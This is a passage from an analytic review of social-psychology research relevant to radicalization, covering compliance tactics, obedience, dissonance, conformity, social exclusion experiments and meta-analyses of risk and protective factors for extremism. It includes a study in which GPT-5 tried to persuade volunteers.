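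The meta-analysis also found that the effect depended on a prosocial cause, such as a charity or public safety. The delay between the two requests made no difference. The results did not show a stronger effect when the first favour was more demanding, although self-perception theory predicts one, since people should infer more about themselves from a more demanding favour.

The opposite tactic is also hard to explain with the theory. People who refuse a huge request are somewhat more likely to grant a moderate one straight afterwards, with a correlation of 0.15 in the same meta-analysis. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, reproduced a classic experiment of this kind. If people had learned from their refusal that they were unhelpful, they should not become more willing to help. The usual explanation is that the person asking seems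 to have made a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. That explanation would not apply to the telephone experiment, where a different organisation made the second request.

A small first request sometimes makes people less likely to help with a larger one. Fish and Kaplan (1974), in *Does a "Foot-in-the-Door" Get You in or out?*, predicted that a first request requiring little effort would substitute for the larger one, because people would feel they had done their part. Their results from 151 people supported this.

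Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that a first request can set off six different processes, including self-perception, a wish to be consistent, conformity, and resentment at being pushed. Some increase compliance and others reduce it, so the result depends on their combined effect. This account fits the experimental findings well, but it would fit any result unless researchers predict beforehand which process will be strongest.

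*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports the most direct check, which repeated the original procedure in Ukraine and Poland in 2003 and again in 2013. The procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. By then, people had also become less willing to comply in general. If few people will help a stranger whether or not they first get a smaller request, detecting a small effect takes a large sample, so the 2013 result does not show that the effect had vanished.

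Even a small effect could be useful to a group that recruits in several steps. But these experiments used one small request followed by one large one. Experiments with many requests in a row are rarer, and the most famous of these was not designed to study the effect of repeated requests.

### Milgram's shocks as repeated small requests

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were fake, and the learner worked for Milgram. The switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in 30 equal steps, and in the first published version 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

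In 1981 the psychologist Stephen Gilbert proposed that the gradual increase in shocks was an important reason people obeyed in Milgram's experiment. A shock of 15 volts does little more than signal a wrong answer. Someone who has given it has little reason to refuse to give 30 volts, and the same applies at each later step. On this account, the experiment repeated the foot-in-the-door procedure 29 times. McCauley and Moskalenko reason similarly when they compare terrorism to a slippery slope.

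Refusals clustered at certain voltages. In that first version, the learner said nothing but pounded on the wall at 300 volts. Nobody had stopped before then, and five of the 14 refusers would not go beyond that shock. In many later versions the learner spoke, and at 150 volts he demanded to be let out. Dominic Packer examined eight of Milgram's experiments in 2008 and found that volunteers were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, although the step to the next switch was no larger than any other. The refusers seem to have responded to a new reason for stopping, so small steps may hide a gradual increase in the shocks better than they hide a change in the situation.

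Volunteers who ignored the demand usually kept going. In one version, 33 of 40 went past 150 volts, and 26 of those reached 450. They may have felt committed by what they had already done, or the people most willing to refuse may have left by then, as probably happened at the Unification Church's workshops.

A direct test of Gilbert's idea has to change the series of shocks, for example by asking people to begin at 150 volts. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński noted that nobody had yet demonstrated his explanation empirically. They then tested it in two studies, reported in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), and neither supported it.

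This weakens the claim that people obeyed Milgram because the shocks began small, but it leaves higher voltages untested. Modern versions end at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and most people get that far anyway. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed all ten switches. Gradual steps could still matter between 150 and 450 volts, because people who refused there would be condemning much more of what they had already done.

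Fear of confrontation may explain more of the obedience. The 2025 article cites an analysis by Künstler, who grouped Milgram's conditions by whether volunteers had to defy the experimenter openly in order to stop. On average, 55% of volunteers gave every shock when they had to do this, compared with 11% when they did not. The gap is large, though the conditions also differed in other ways. Respect for science seems to matter less. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) found that people were about as obedient when the experimenters presented the study as marketing research.

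A recruit who stays for another lecture may therefore be avoiding an awkward scene, without having become any more committed.

### Whether acting against a belief changes the belief

Obedience is a change in behaviour. The slippery slope model also requires people's beliefs to move, as they try to relieve their cognitive dissonance.

Psychologists have mostly studied this with a design called induced compliance, in which they get people to argue for something they oppose and then measure their attitudes. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that a dull task was interesting. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. According to dissonance theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who received $1 needed another and justified the lie by deciding that the task had not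 been so bad.

Later experimenters usually varied students' freedom to refuse instead of the payment. They told some students to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write it but reminded them that they could refuse. Students who felt free to refuse could not blame the experimenter, so they should have felt more dissonance and changed their opinions more. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students argued for banning alcohol on campus, and free choice had a very large effect, though each group contained only ten people.

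Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based a much larger experiment on that one. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the essays argued for raising tuition fees, and students were told that a university committee would use the arguments to make its decision. One group could choose whether to write the essay, and another was told to write it. A third group freely chose to suggest other topics for the committee to study. Most students had given their opinion of the fee increase at least a week earlier.

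| Average answer | Chose to argue for the increase | Told to argue for the increase | Chose to write on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

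Free choice made no detectable difference. Writing the essay had a small but detectable effect, about half a point on a nine-point scale beyond the change in students who wrote about something else. Most of the essay writers remained firmly against higher fees.

The students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who chose to write, the ones who felt worst ended up less favourable to the increase, so the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge another explanation: people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. If so, the warning sign in a group is members composing its arguments themselves, as Vincent's cellmates required him to do every day.

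In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply to critics on behalf of the replication team. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who received instructions still felt moderately free, scoring 4.44 out of 9. These students may have felt dissonance too, which would explain why their attitudes changed as much as the others'. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms keep telling people they can withdraw. They also reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

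Sleegers and colleagues reply that participants given little choice felt even freer in nine earlier studies than in theirs, yet researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. They also suggest that students with strong opinions about fees may have both felt more pressured and been less likely to change their minds, which would produce Pauer's correlation without any dissonance.

The objection about choice is reasonable, but it works only if dissonance reaches full strength at a freedom rating below 4.44 and then stops rising. The two groups differed by about two points in how free they felt, so if dissonance rose steadily with freedom, students who felt freer should have changed at least slightly more on average. Dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether dissonance levels off in this way.

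The critics also blamed the short unrelated task before the essay, the length of the essays, and stress from the pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues answer that if a few minutes of another task can remove the effect, it would hardly ever occur in daily life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. They also examined 104 induced-compliance studies, and apart from their own, the average group had about 17 people. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of the earlier studies had that many. With samples so small, many of the published positive results could be flukes, especially if researchers didn't publish their failures.

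The replication paper says that it tested one design and does not refute dissonance theory. But its results remove much of the support for the popular claim that a group changes recruits most when it lets them feel they chose each step.

### Sunk costs and gradual wrongdoing

People can also become more committed without changing their values, by trying to rescue an earlier decision. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a course of action because one has already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play an executive dividing another $20 million in research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen which division to fund the first time, and then learned it had done badly, gave that division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the same failure from somebody else gave it less than $10 million.

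*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, combined the research that followed. People tended to persist more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more. They persisted less when they had information about what else they could do with the money. Friends and work outside a group help people leave, plausibly because they too make people aware of alternatives. But most of the evidence concerns business decisions, often imaginary ones, whereas a member who leaves a group may lose their home and everyone they know.

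Doing something wrong differs from staying in a failing project, and experiments on gradual wrongdoing have produced conflicting results. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues paid people for solving problems and let them report their own scores. More people cheated in the last round if the reward for cheating had risen gradually than if it had jumped.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found the opposite. In four experiments, Köbis and colleagues used a game in which players competed for a contract and could bribe an official. Players were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so right away than when they had first committed a minor form of it, possibly because each bribe in a series has to be justified, while a single large one can seem like an exception.

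Neither game involved a leader or friends who had already gone further. Together, the games show that small steps do not always lead people further than a sudden offer would. The sudden leaps that McCauley and Moskalenko consider uncommon may therefore need more attention.

### When beliefs move during an argument

Recruits also hear arguments, and until recently researchers nearly always measured belief only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also measured it during the conversation. American volunteers rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-5 then argued for the side they leaned against. In the standard version of the experiment, it sent four messages within ten minutes, and the volunteers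 gave a new rating after each one. They learned only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by how their ratings changed over time. One group of 44 barely moved, with an average final change of about 4 points. In the other group of 40, the average final change was about 44 points. Most of that movement came early, and these people then drifted partly back towards their original view and settled.

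The isolated recruit in the Friedkin–Johnsen example also moved furthest in the first round. But that recruit's opinion would never drift back if the persuader never changed position. Some of the volunteers may have drifted back because they thought of replies after the first surprise, or regretted an exaggerated rating.

The pattern is provisional. A procedure that sorts people into two groups by their ratings will tend to separate those who changed their ratings from those who didn't, even if there are no natural types. Answering the same question after every message may also make people try to be consistent. The comparison group, who discussed an unrelated topic, had only 9 of the 171 people in the main comparison, while the other 162 were in the three groups that GPT-5 tried to persuade.

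The volunteers also argued with a stranger, about claims they could accept without giving anything up. They did this for minutes, while Lofland and Stark's converts took weeks or months. A volunteer whose belief falls back after the second message can close the window, but a recruit who has moved in with the group will keep hearing its arguments.

We cannot learn from experiments lasting minutes whether such small changes add up over months. Suppose each essay in the dissonance replication moved a student half a point. If none of that change faded, a student starting at 1.6 would reach the middle of the nine-point scale after seven essays. If half of the accumulated change faded before each new essay, the student would never move more than one point from where they started. Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after a single essay, so their results are compatible with either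 pattern.

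## Experiments on isolation and group pressure

The volunteers who argued with GPT-5 had nobody with them to say its arguments were weak. A guest at a recruitment workshop may be worse off, because everyone else in the room agrees with the persuader. Groups that practise milieu control keep people in that situation. Psychologists can't take away someone's friends for an experiment, but they can surround a person with strangers who all agree with one another, or have strangers ignore that person, and see what changes.

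### One ally against a unanimous group

In Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), groups of college men said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. All but one of the men in each group worked for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant answered near the end. The 123 real participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these trials.

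About three-quarters of participants went along with the group at least once, and the rest never did, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. Most of those who went along knew the answer was wrong and gave it to avoid standing out. Most of the prisoners in China likewise complied without converting.

When one of Asch's helpers gave the correct answer, conformity fell by about 80%, which would bring the error rate down to roughly 7%. If people simply gave equal weight to each of six others, one dissenter would reduce the majority's influence by only a sixth. A recruit's outside friends may therefore help even if the group outnumbers them.

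What the ally does next also matters. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), a teaching guide, describes one version of the experiment in which the ally joined the majority and another in which he left. Participants made fewer errors after he left than after he changed sides. In a third version, the others all began with correct answers and gradually switched, until all of them were wrong by the sixth trial. Participants could stay independent while one other person still gave the right answer, but conformed more once that person switched. If friendships work the same way, a person would be more likely to give in to a group after a friend joins it than after a friend moves abroad.

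The basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants and five helpers per group, and found an error rate of 33%. They cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, most of them with male American students, that found an average of 25%.

Comparing the lengths of lines is easy, though, and participants in Asch's experiment had nothing at stake. When Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%. Payment may help only with easy questions. In an earlier experiment that they describe, 90 people answered questions as eyewitnesses, and the chance of a $20 prize roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Whether a preacher speaks for God is a hard question, so caring about the answer could make recruits rely more on the people around them.

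Franzen and Mader also found a conformity rate of 38% on political statements. They describe a smaller study, with 58 participants, in which 38% of those who joined a group discussion changed their position on a local issue, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their position. The discussion supplied arguments as well as pressure, so it is unclear which of the two changed people's minds.

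Franzen and Mader measured personality traits, including intelligence and self-esteem, and found a convincing link to conformity only for openness. Barker similarly found no strong sign that Unification Church members were more suggestible than other people.

### Exclusion followed by an invitation

Asch's participants were outnumbered, but nobody shunned them. To study exclusion, psychologists often use Cyberball, an online game in which the participant throws a ball back and forth with two or three computer-controlled players. In the exclusion condition, the other players throw the ball to the participant twice and then never again. The game takes only a few minutes, but excluded people report lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaning.

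Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish*, reviewed experiments that excluded people and then measured their interest in radical groups or actions. In one experiment, Hales and Williams (2018), in *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism*, excluded some participants from a game, then had someone invite participants to a meeting of a campus group that wanted lower tuition fees. The group proposed to blockade the campus and disrupt classes, according to Neuroscience News' *Probing the Pain of Ostracism*. Excluded participants said they were more willing to attend. In a second experiment, excluded participants were more open to joining a gang.

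In a 2015 experiment, Knapton and colleagues asked students for their views on tuition fees, then staged a rejection and a welcome. An organisation that favoured fees rejected the students because of their views, while another, which had rioted and vandalised property in protest against fees, accepted them. The rejected students were especially willing to act against the organisation that had turned them away, apparently because they wanted to belong to the other one.

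In a later experiment, Renström and colleagues had participants create a social media profile that received a single "like". The person who liked it then asked for their opinion of his political group, whose events had sometimes ended in violence. Some excluded participants came to identify with the group and were more willing to demonstrate or donate money for it. The results were the same for left-wing and right-wing groups, but all participants already shared the group's general outlook.

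The people most affected in both experiments were high in rejection sensitivity, a tendency to expect rejection anxiously and overreact to it. A third experiment, by some of the same researchers, also found this. *Ostracism drives group moralization and extreme group behavior*, by other researchers, found the strongest effects in people with a strong need to belong, who saw their own group's values as more moral after being excluded. The repeated result for rejection sensitivity is less likely to be chance than a single result, but independent teams have yet to establish which kind of person is most at risk.

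Excluding people and then having a friendly stranger invite them to join a group is reasonably close to how some real recruitment happens. But as Pfundmair and colleagues acknowledge, the offer of acceptance makes it unclear how much of the effect came from exclusion alone. A full test would also need people who are excluded but not invited.

Hales tested something close to this in a 2014 master's thesis, *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*. Exclusion made participants more willing to attend a meeting after a recruitment attempt, but it made no difference in a follow-up experiment without personal contact. Hales suggests that exclusion matters only if the person has already met a member. This would fit Lofland and Stark's emphasis on bonds with members, but Hales proposed it after the replication failed. The two experiments in the 2018 article do not include the failed one.

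Pfundmair did find an effect without an offer of acceptance. In one version of a 2019 study, two supposed partners in a video call stopped listening to the participant and talked to each other. Excluded participants were more willing to destroy property for the Animal Liberation Front, and a reduced sense of control seemed to explain why.

### Young men open to jihadist causes

Most of these experiments used students, few of whom would ever join a violent group. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) instead surveyed 535 men from the Moroccan community in and around Barcelona. 267 of them said they were willing to defend values that jihadist groups promote, for example by joining violent protests or funding an armed group.

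Only 38 of the 267 agreed to a brain scan. Nineteen of them played Cyberball with three players who had Spanish names and passed them the ball twice in 30 throws. The other 19 got the ball a third of the time.

Before and after the game, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for 12 values, from 1 to 7. Six of each man's values were "sacred": he refused to give them up even for benefits such as a better economy for his community. He would have traded the other six. Before the game, average willingness was 4.7 for sacred values and 3.3 for tradable ones. Exclusion raised willingness for the tradable values but not for the sacred ones.

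The reported effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.6.

In the scanner, sacred values produced more activity than tradable ones in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that other researchers have linked to retrieving rules. The difference was smaller in the excluded men. Pretus and colleagues conclude that exclusion had partly made tradable values sacred.

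Their more direct test barely supports that conclusion. They offered the trades again after the scan, and the excluded men refused an average of 1.5 out of six, compared with 1.25 for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only 27 men have results for this test, so it could also have missed a real effect. A simpler reading is that exclusion made the men more willing to fight for values they would still have traded.

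Another problem is that the other players had Spanish names, so the men may have reacted to what looked like an ethnic insult rather than to being left out. A third group, left out by players with Moroccan-sounding names, could have separated the two explanations.

### How much a lonely few minutes can show

Cyberball strongly affects people's feelings, but those feelings are only weakly linked to extremism. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) combined 248 results from 75 samples. Extremism had a correlation of -0.09 with how far people felt that needs such as belonging, self-esteem and respect were being met, and of 0.21 with how strongly they desired these things. Taken separately, belonging and related needs had no reliable link to extremism.

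These figures allow a rough estimate of how much exclusion increases extremism. In the Barcelona study, exclusion lowered the men's sense that their needs were met, an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. If exclusion leads to extremism only through unmet needs, the correlation between the two would be about 0.05 (0.5 × 0.09). If half of all participants would go to a radical group's meeting, this correlation would mean that about 52% of excluded people would go, compared with about 48% of the rest. The estimate could be too low, because exclusion may also work in other ways, such as by making people angry.

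Exclusion outside the laboratory is usually worse than being left out of an online game of catch. Büttner, Jauch and colleagues point out in *It will (never) stop hurting* that many people are excluded over long periods, and ask whether this makes them more or less sensitive to it. A man whose family has cut him off loses people who knew him before he met the group and would notice how much he had changed. Being ignored by strangers in a game involves no such loss, so we can learn little about its effects from these experiments.

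Participants in an experiment also give up nothing by saying yes to a meeting. The guests Barker studied had made a much bigger commitment by agreeing to spend days at a workshop, and few of them joined.

Extreme commitment can cause isolation as well as follow from it. In a 2020 study by Hales and Williams, people read descriptions of 40 individuals and were especially willing to shun those who belonged to groups that used extreme methods. Excluded people may also withdraw. Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research*, reports that young adults who felt excluded for their politics were less willing to engage with the other side. Someone who joins a radical group for company could therefore lose their relationships outside it.

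*Social exclusion in the lives of terrorists* (2026) notes that the claim about exclusion has rested on anecdotes and experiments, with little systematic evidence from terrorists' lives. Case histories could show whether the claim holds for people who become violent.

### Uncertainty about oneself

The psychologist Michael Hogg gives a different reason why people who have lost their place might be drawn to a rigid group. His uncertainty-identity theory is that people who are unsure who they are or how to behave look for a group that will tell them, and that groups with sharp boundaries, similar members and strict rules do this best.

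To test the theory, Hogg and his colleagues typically ask people to write about what makes them feel either uncertain or certain about themselves and their future, then to rate how strongly they identify with a group. In a 2010 experiment, feeling uncertain made Australian students identify more strongly with a radical student group.

The theory also fits Barker's finding that members of the Unification Church tended to have wanted "something" without knowing what. Other results count against it as an explanation of the exclusion experiments. In Hales's thesis, excluded participants became less certain about themselves, but this did not account for their greater interest in the group. Wood and Hales found no reliable link between extremism and a set of needs that included certainty and meaning. Uncertainty may still make a clear doctrine attractive to someone who has just left home or lost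 a job, but participants' ratings of a group on paper are weak evidence for this.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Once a person has joined, they may talk mostly with people who agree with them, which tends to make everyone's opinions more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarization.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated this in 2005 with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed three issues in small groups with others from their own city, and gave their opinions anonymously before and after.

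| Issue | Boulder, before | Boulder, after | Colorado Springs, before | Colorado Springs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty on global warming | In favour | More strongly in favour | Many neutral | Opposed |
| Affirmative action | Mildly in favour | More in favour | Opposed | More strongly opposed |
| Civil unions for same-sex couples | In favour | More strongly in favour | Opposed | More strongly opposed |

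Members of each group also agreed with one another more afterwards. The answers were anonymous, so people had probably changed their views, whereas most of the men who gave in to Asch's majority only pretended to agree. However, no group mixed people from the two cities, so some of the change may have come from spending longer on the issue, regardless of who else was in the group.

Experiments support both of McCauley and Moskalenko's explanations, one-sided arguments and admiration for the most committed members. To separate the two, researchers have let people see either one another's arguments or only one another's positions. Opinions shift in both cases, but Daniel Isenberg found in a 1986 review that arguments had the larger effect.

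Suppose six people who lean towards a boycott each know two reasons for it and one against, and all the reasons are different. After they share all their reasons, everyone knows 12 for the boycott and six against. Each person used to know one more reason for it than against it, and now knows six more. Nobody has lied or ignored an objection, but the 12 reasons are not a fair sample, because they come from people who already leaned towards a boycott.

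The other explanation is that members judge their own commitment against that of the people around them. A member who would attend one protest a month may feel committed among old friends but half-hearted among people who go every week. If that member starts going every two weeks, the group's average rises, which raises the standard for the next person.

Outside friends who disagree with the group can supply the missing arguments and a different idea of what is normal.

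## Surveys of risk and protective factors

Psychologists can run experiments in which strangers briefly ignore a volunteer, but they can't assign people a criminal record, unemployment or a militant brother. Surveys let researchers test whether people who already have these experiences or relatives are more likely to support violence. By early 2020, there was enough of this research for Wolfowicz and colleagues to combine 127 studies from democratic countries, containing 206 samples and about 1,300 estimates. They looked for risk factors, which are associated with more radicalization, and protective factors, which are associated with less. Neither term implies that the factor causes the difference.

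### How a meta-analysis pools correlations

A meta-analysis averages estimates of the same relationship from different studies. Wolfowicz and colleagues turned each result into a correlation, *r*, and then moved it to a scale called Fisher's *z*, on which the sampling error depends only on the number of people, *n*:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with variance 1 / (n − 3)

They gave each sample the weight

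w = 1 / [1 / (n − 3) + τ²]

where τ² (tau squared) is an estimate of how much the true relationship varies from one study to another. The pooled figure is the weighted average of the *z* values, turned back into a correlation.

Suppose one study of 103 people finds a correlation of 0.1 and another, of 403 people, finds 0.3. If the true correlation is the same everywhere, τ² is 0, the weights are 100 and 400, and the pooled correlation is 0.26. If τ² is 0.01, the weights are 50 and 80 and the pooled correlation is about 0.23. The small study gets a larger share of the weight in the second case because the true correlation varies between settings and each study measures it in only one.

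A pooled correlation can hide large differences between settings. Across 21 samples, weak social integration has a pooled correlation of 0.20 with radical attitudes, but the samples differ so much that the true correlation in any one setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

### The strongest and weakest factors

The table gives pooled correlations from the review. A dash means there was no pooled estimate, and † marks figures that chance could easily explain.

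| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in obeying the law | −0.55 | – | −0.22 |
| Involved parents | −0.10 | – | −0.06 |
| Education | −0.07 | −0.03† | −0.04† |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06† | 0.19 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20† |
| Quest for significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
| Perceived discrimination | 0.15 | 0.37† | – |
| Radical or delinquent friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
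| Weak social integration | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Commitment to a cause | – | 0.43 | – |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A belief in obeying the law was the factor most strongly related to radical attitudes, followed by seeing opponents as less than human (0.43) and exaggerated ideas of manliness (0.42). Depression (0.00) and being an immigrant (0.01) were practically unrelated to radical attitudes, and the figure for religiosity (0.05) could easily be due to chance.

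For radical intentions, the strongest factors were identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or cause (0.52), and obsessive passion for a cause (0.50). Education and income were among the weakest. For behaviour, having been in prison had the largest correlation (0.63), followed by being male, a recent job loss (0.37) and a criminal record. People who had grown up in religious homes or converted to a religion were hardly more likely than others to have been violent (0.01 for each).

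Many of the stronger factors are also associated with ordinary crime, including low self-control, thrill-seeking and trouble with the police. Some factors central to theories of radicalization have only small correlations with it. These include the quest for significance, which Kruglanski puts at the root of violent extremism, and uncertainty (0.07 for attitudes and 0.05 for intentions). However, the review describes uncertainty as anxiety about possible harm, which is not quite the same as the doubt about oneself in Hogg's theory.

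A belief in obeying the law seems a good example of a prior commitment, since a person can compare each new request with the rule. The −0.55 comes from only three studies, and the questions overlap, since someone who thinks a bombing was justified is unlikely to say that people must always obey the law. The −0.22 for behaviour is more informative because it concerns what people did, and it is still the strongest protective figure of that kind in the review.

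Most factors correlate less strongly with radical behaviour than with radical attitudes. Unemployment, being male and having radical friends are exceptions, so Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that they may help explain why a few radicals turn to violence. The evidence on friends is weak, however, because leaving out one study lowers the correlation with behaviour from 0.30 to 0.18, almost the same as the correlation with attitudes.

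The results for unemployment are inconsistent. Its correlation with behaviour is 0.29 in two European studies and 0.06 in two American ones, and an earlier study found that 90% of a group of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the population. The choice of comparison group may also affect the results, because a factor that distinguishes terrorists from the public may only distinguish radicals, violent or not, from everyone else. Of the 12 studies that looked only at behaviour, five compared terrorists with the public and seven with non-violent radicals.

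### Protective factors in young people

Duindam, van Loon and Lösel (2025), in *Protective factors against extremism and violent radicalization in youth*, pooled 41 studies of 55,563 young people. They sorted the possible protective factors into 12 domains and found that six went with less extremism:

| Domain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| School achievement | −0.21 |
| Being female | −0.16 |
| Helpful and sociable behaviour | −0.14 |
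| Positive parental involvement | −0.13 |
| Fair treatment by authorities | −0.11 |
| Positive contact with other groups | −0.10 |

The other six domains showed no overall protection. One of them, a positive outlook on life, was more protective in samples with more girls. School achievement was more protective against right-wing and religious extremism than against left-wing extremism.

Even the figure for school achievement is small. It means that about 57 of every 100 pupils in the upper half for achievement will be in the lower half for extremism, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Good marks may protect pupils by giving them a future to lose, but a quick temper or trouble at home could also lower their marks and make extremism more appealing.

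Parents' involvement has a similarly small correlation in both reviews. Relatives' beliefs may matter more than how close the family is. *Is radicalization a family issue?* pooled 33 studies of 148,081 people and found a correlation of about −0.06 between commitment to one's family and radicalization. The correlation was about 0.25 for having extremist relatives and slightly higher for having parents who taught mistrust of other cultures. This fits the contrast between the Freedom Summer volunteers and the workshop guests, whose choices depended on how their friends saw the next step. But relatives share neighbourhoods, grievances and sometimes enemies, so they may become radical for the same reasons without influencing one another.

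### Why social integration has only a small correlation

Many European programmes try to prevent radicalization by helping people feel part of society and trust its institutions. Wolfowicz's *Does context matter?* reanalysed the 2021 data by region and found that both factors are fairly weakly related to radicalization, and even more weakly in Europe. The correlation between integration and radical attitudes is 0.16 in European studies. Moving people from the lower half of the population for integration to the upper half would be a much larger change than real programmes achieve. Even that would reduce the share of them in the upper half for radical attitudes only from about 55% to 45%, if the whole correlation were causal.

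This weakens the case for programmes that treat poor integration as the main cause of radicalization. It counts less against the idea that social embedding protects people, because the review defines integration as attachment to the society one lives in, and people can lack that attachment but still have family who would notice if they withdrew. Measures of relationships are closer to embedding, but they also have small correlations with radical attitudes: 0.16 for a lack of social contacts, −0.12 for feeling supported and −0.09 for having friends from other groups. Having friends mostly of one's own background has a larger correlation of 0.31, or 0.22 without one unusual study.

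A survey of the public can also miss protection that works only when somebody is trying to recruit a person. Suppose that half of 10,000 people have close friends outside any group, and that recruiters approach 50 people with such friends and 50 without. If five of the first 50 join and 20 of the second, close friends cut the risk by three-quarters. But the correlation between lacking friends and joining, across all 10,000, is only 0.03, since 9,900 of them never had an invitation to refuse. (These numbers are invented.)

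Criminologists use the term "buffer" for a factor that helps only when a risk is present. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that they could pool only direct relationships, so their results cannot show how well any factor works as a buffer. The best evidence on buffers still comes from studies like Galanter's, in which everyone had met the recruiters.

### Twelve factors compared in 40 countries

Pooling one factor at a time leaves another question open, because the factors overlap. People who feel discriminated against are often angry, for example, so either one could account for the other's correlation. Bélanger and colleagues therefore measured the 12 factors with the largest pooled correlations with radical intentions in the same people:

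- identity fusion, commitment to the cause, and obsessive passion for it
- anger and other negative emotions
- perceived discrimination, and a belief that the group gets less than it deserves
- a belief that the group is superior
- past activism, and an intention to take part in activism
- radical attitudes, and moral neutralization, which means finding justifications for violence

The researchers surveyed 10,407 people online in 2023. The respondents were Muslims in 11 countries, Hindus in India, and supporters of the main governing party in the other 28. In the United States, the researchers also surveyed Republicans, whose party did not hold the presidency at the time. To measure radical intentions, they asked how willing people were to take actions such as physically attacking those who ridiculed or opposed their party or religion.

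The researchers analysed the answers with a random forest, a machine-learning method that predicts each person's answer from all the factors. They ranked each factor by how much the predictions worsened when its values were shuffled among people. They also used a regression to compare people in the same country who were alike on the other factors. They ran this regression both on all the samples together and on each sample separately, pooling the separate results.

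Moral neutralization, obsessive passion and perceived discrimination were the strongest factors in all three. In the main regression their coefficients, which show how much willingness to use violence rose with each factor, were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24. Once the analysis included these factors, the kind of group a person supported added little. Identity fusion, the strongest factor in the earlier review, mattered much less.

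Perceived discrimination previously had the weakest statistical support of the candidate factors. Its earlier correlation of 0.37 came from two samples totaling 115 people and could easily have been chance, so the larger survey adds a good deal of evidence. The weaker result for identity fusion is harder to interpret. If feeling at one with a cause leads people to become obsessed with it, and the obsession makes them willing to use violence, then comparing people who are equally obsessed will hide most of fusion's effect.

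The choice of respondents limits the result. A supporter of Canada's Liberal Party counted as experiencing discrimination if people had talked down to them for supporting it. Members of persecuted minorities face much worse, and most of the parties were in power. Hardly any of the respondents can have been close to violence, and their average willingness to use it was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The result for moral neutralization is unsurprising, since people who find violence easy to justify will be readier to say they would use it.

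To get closer to real violence, the researchers gave a shorter questionnaire to 80 men in Spanish prisons for jihadist offences. The men who were more willing to use violence again scored higher on moral neutralization and obsessive passion. The link with perceived discrimination was weaker and could have been zero. Because all 80 were offenders, the comparison shows how those still willing to use violence differed from other prisoners, but not how the offenders had differed from other Muslims in Spain. Prisoners also have good reasons to give reassuring answers.

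### Obsessive and harmonious passion

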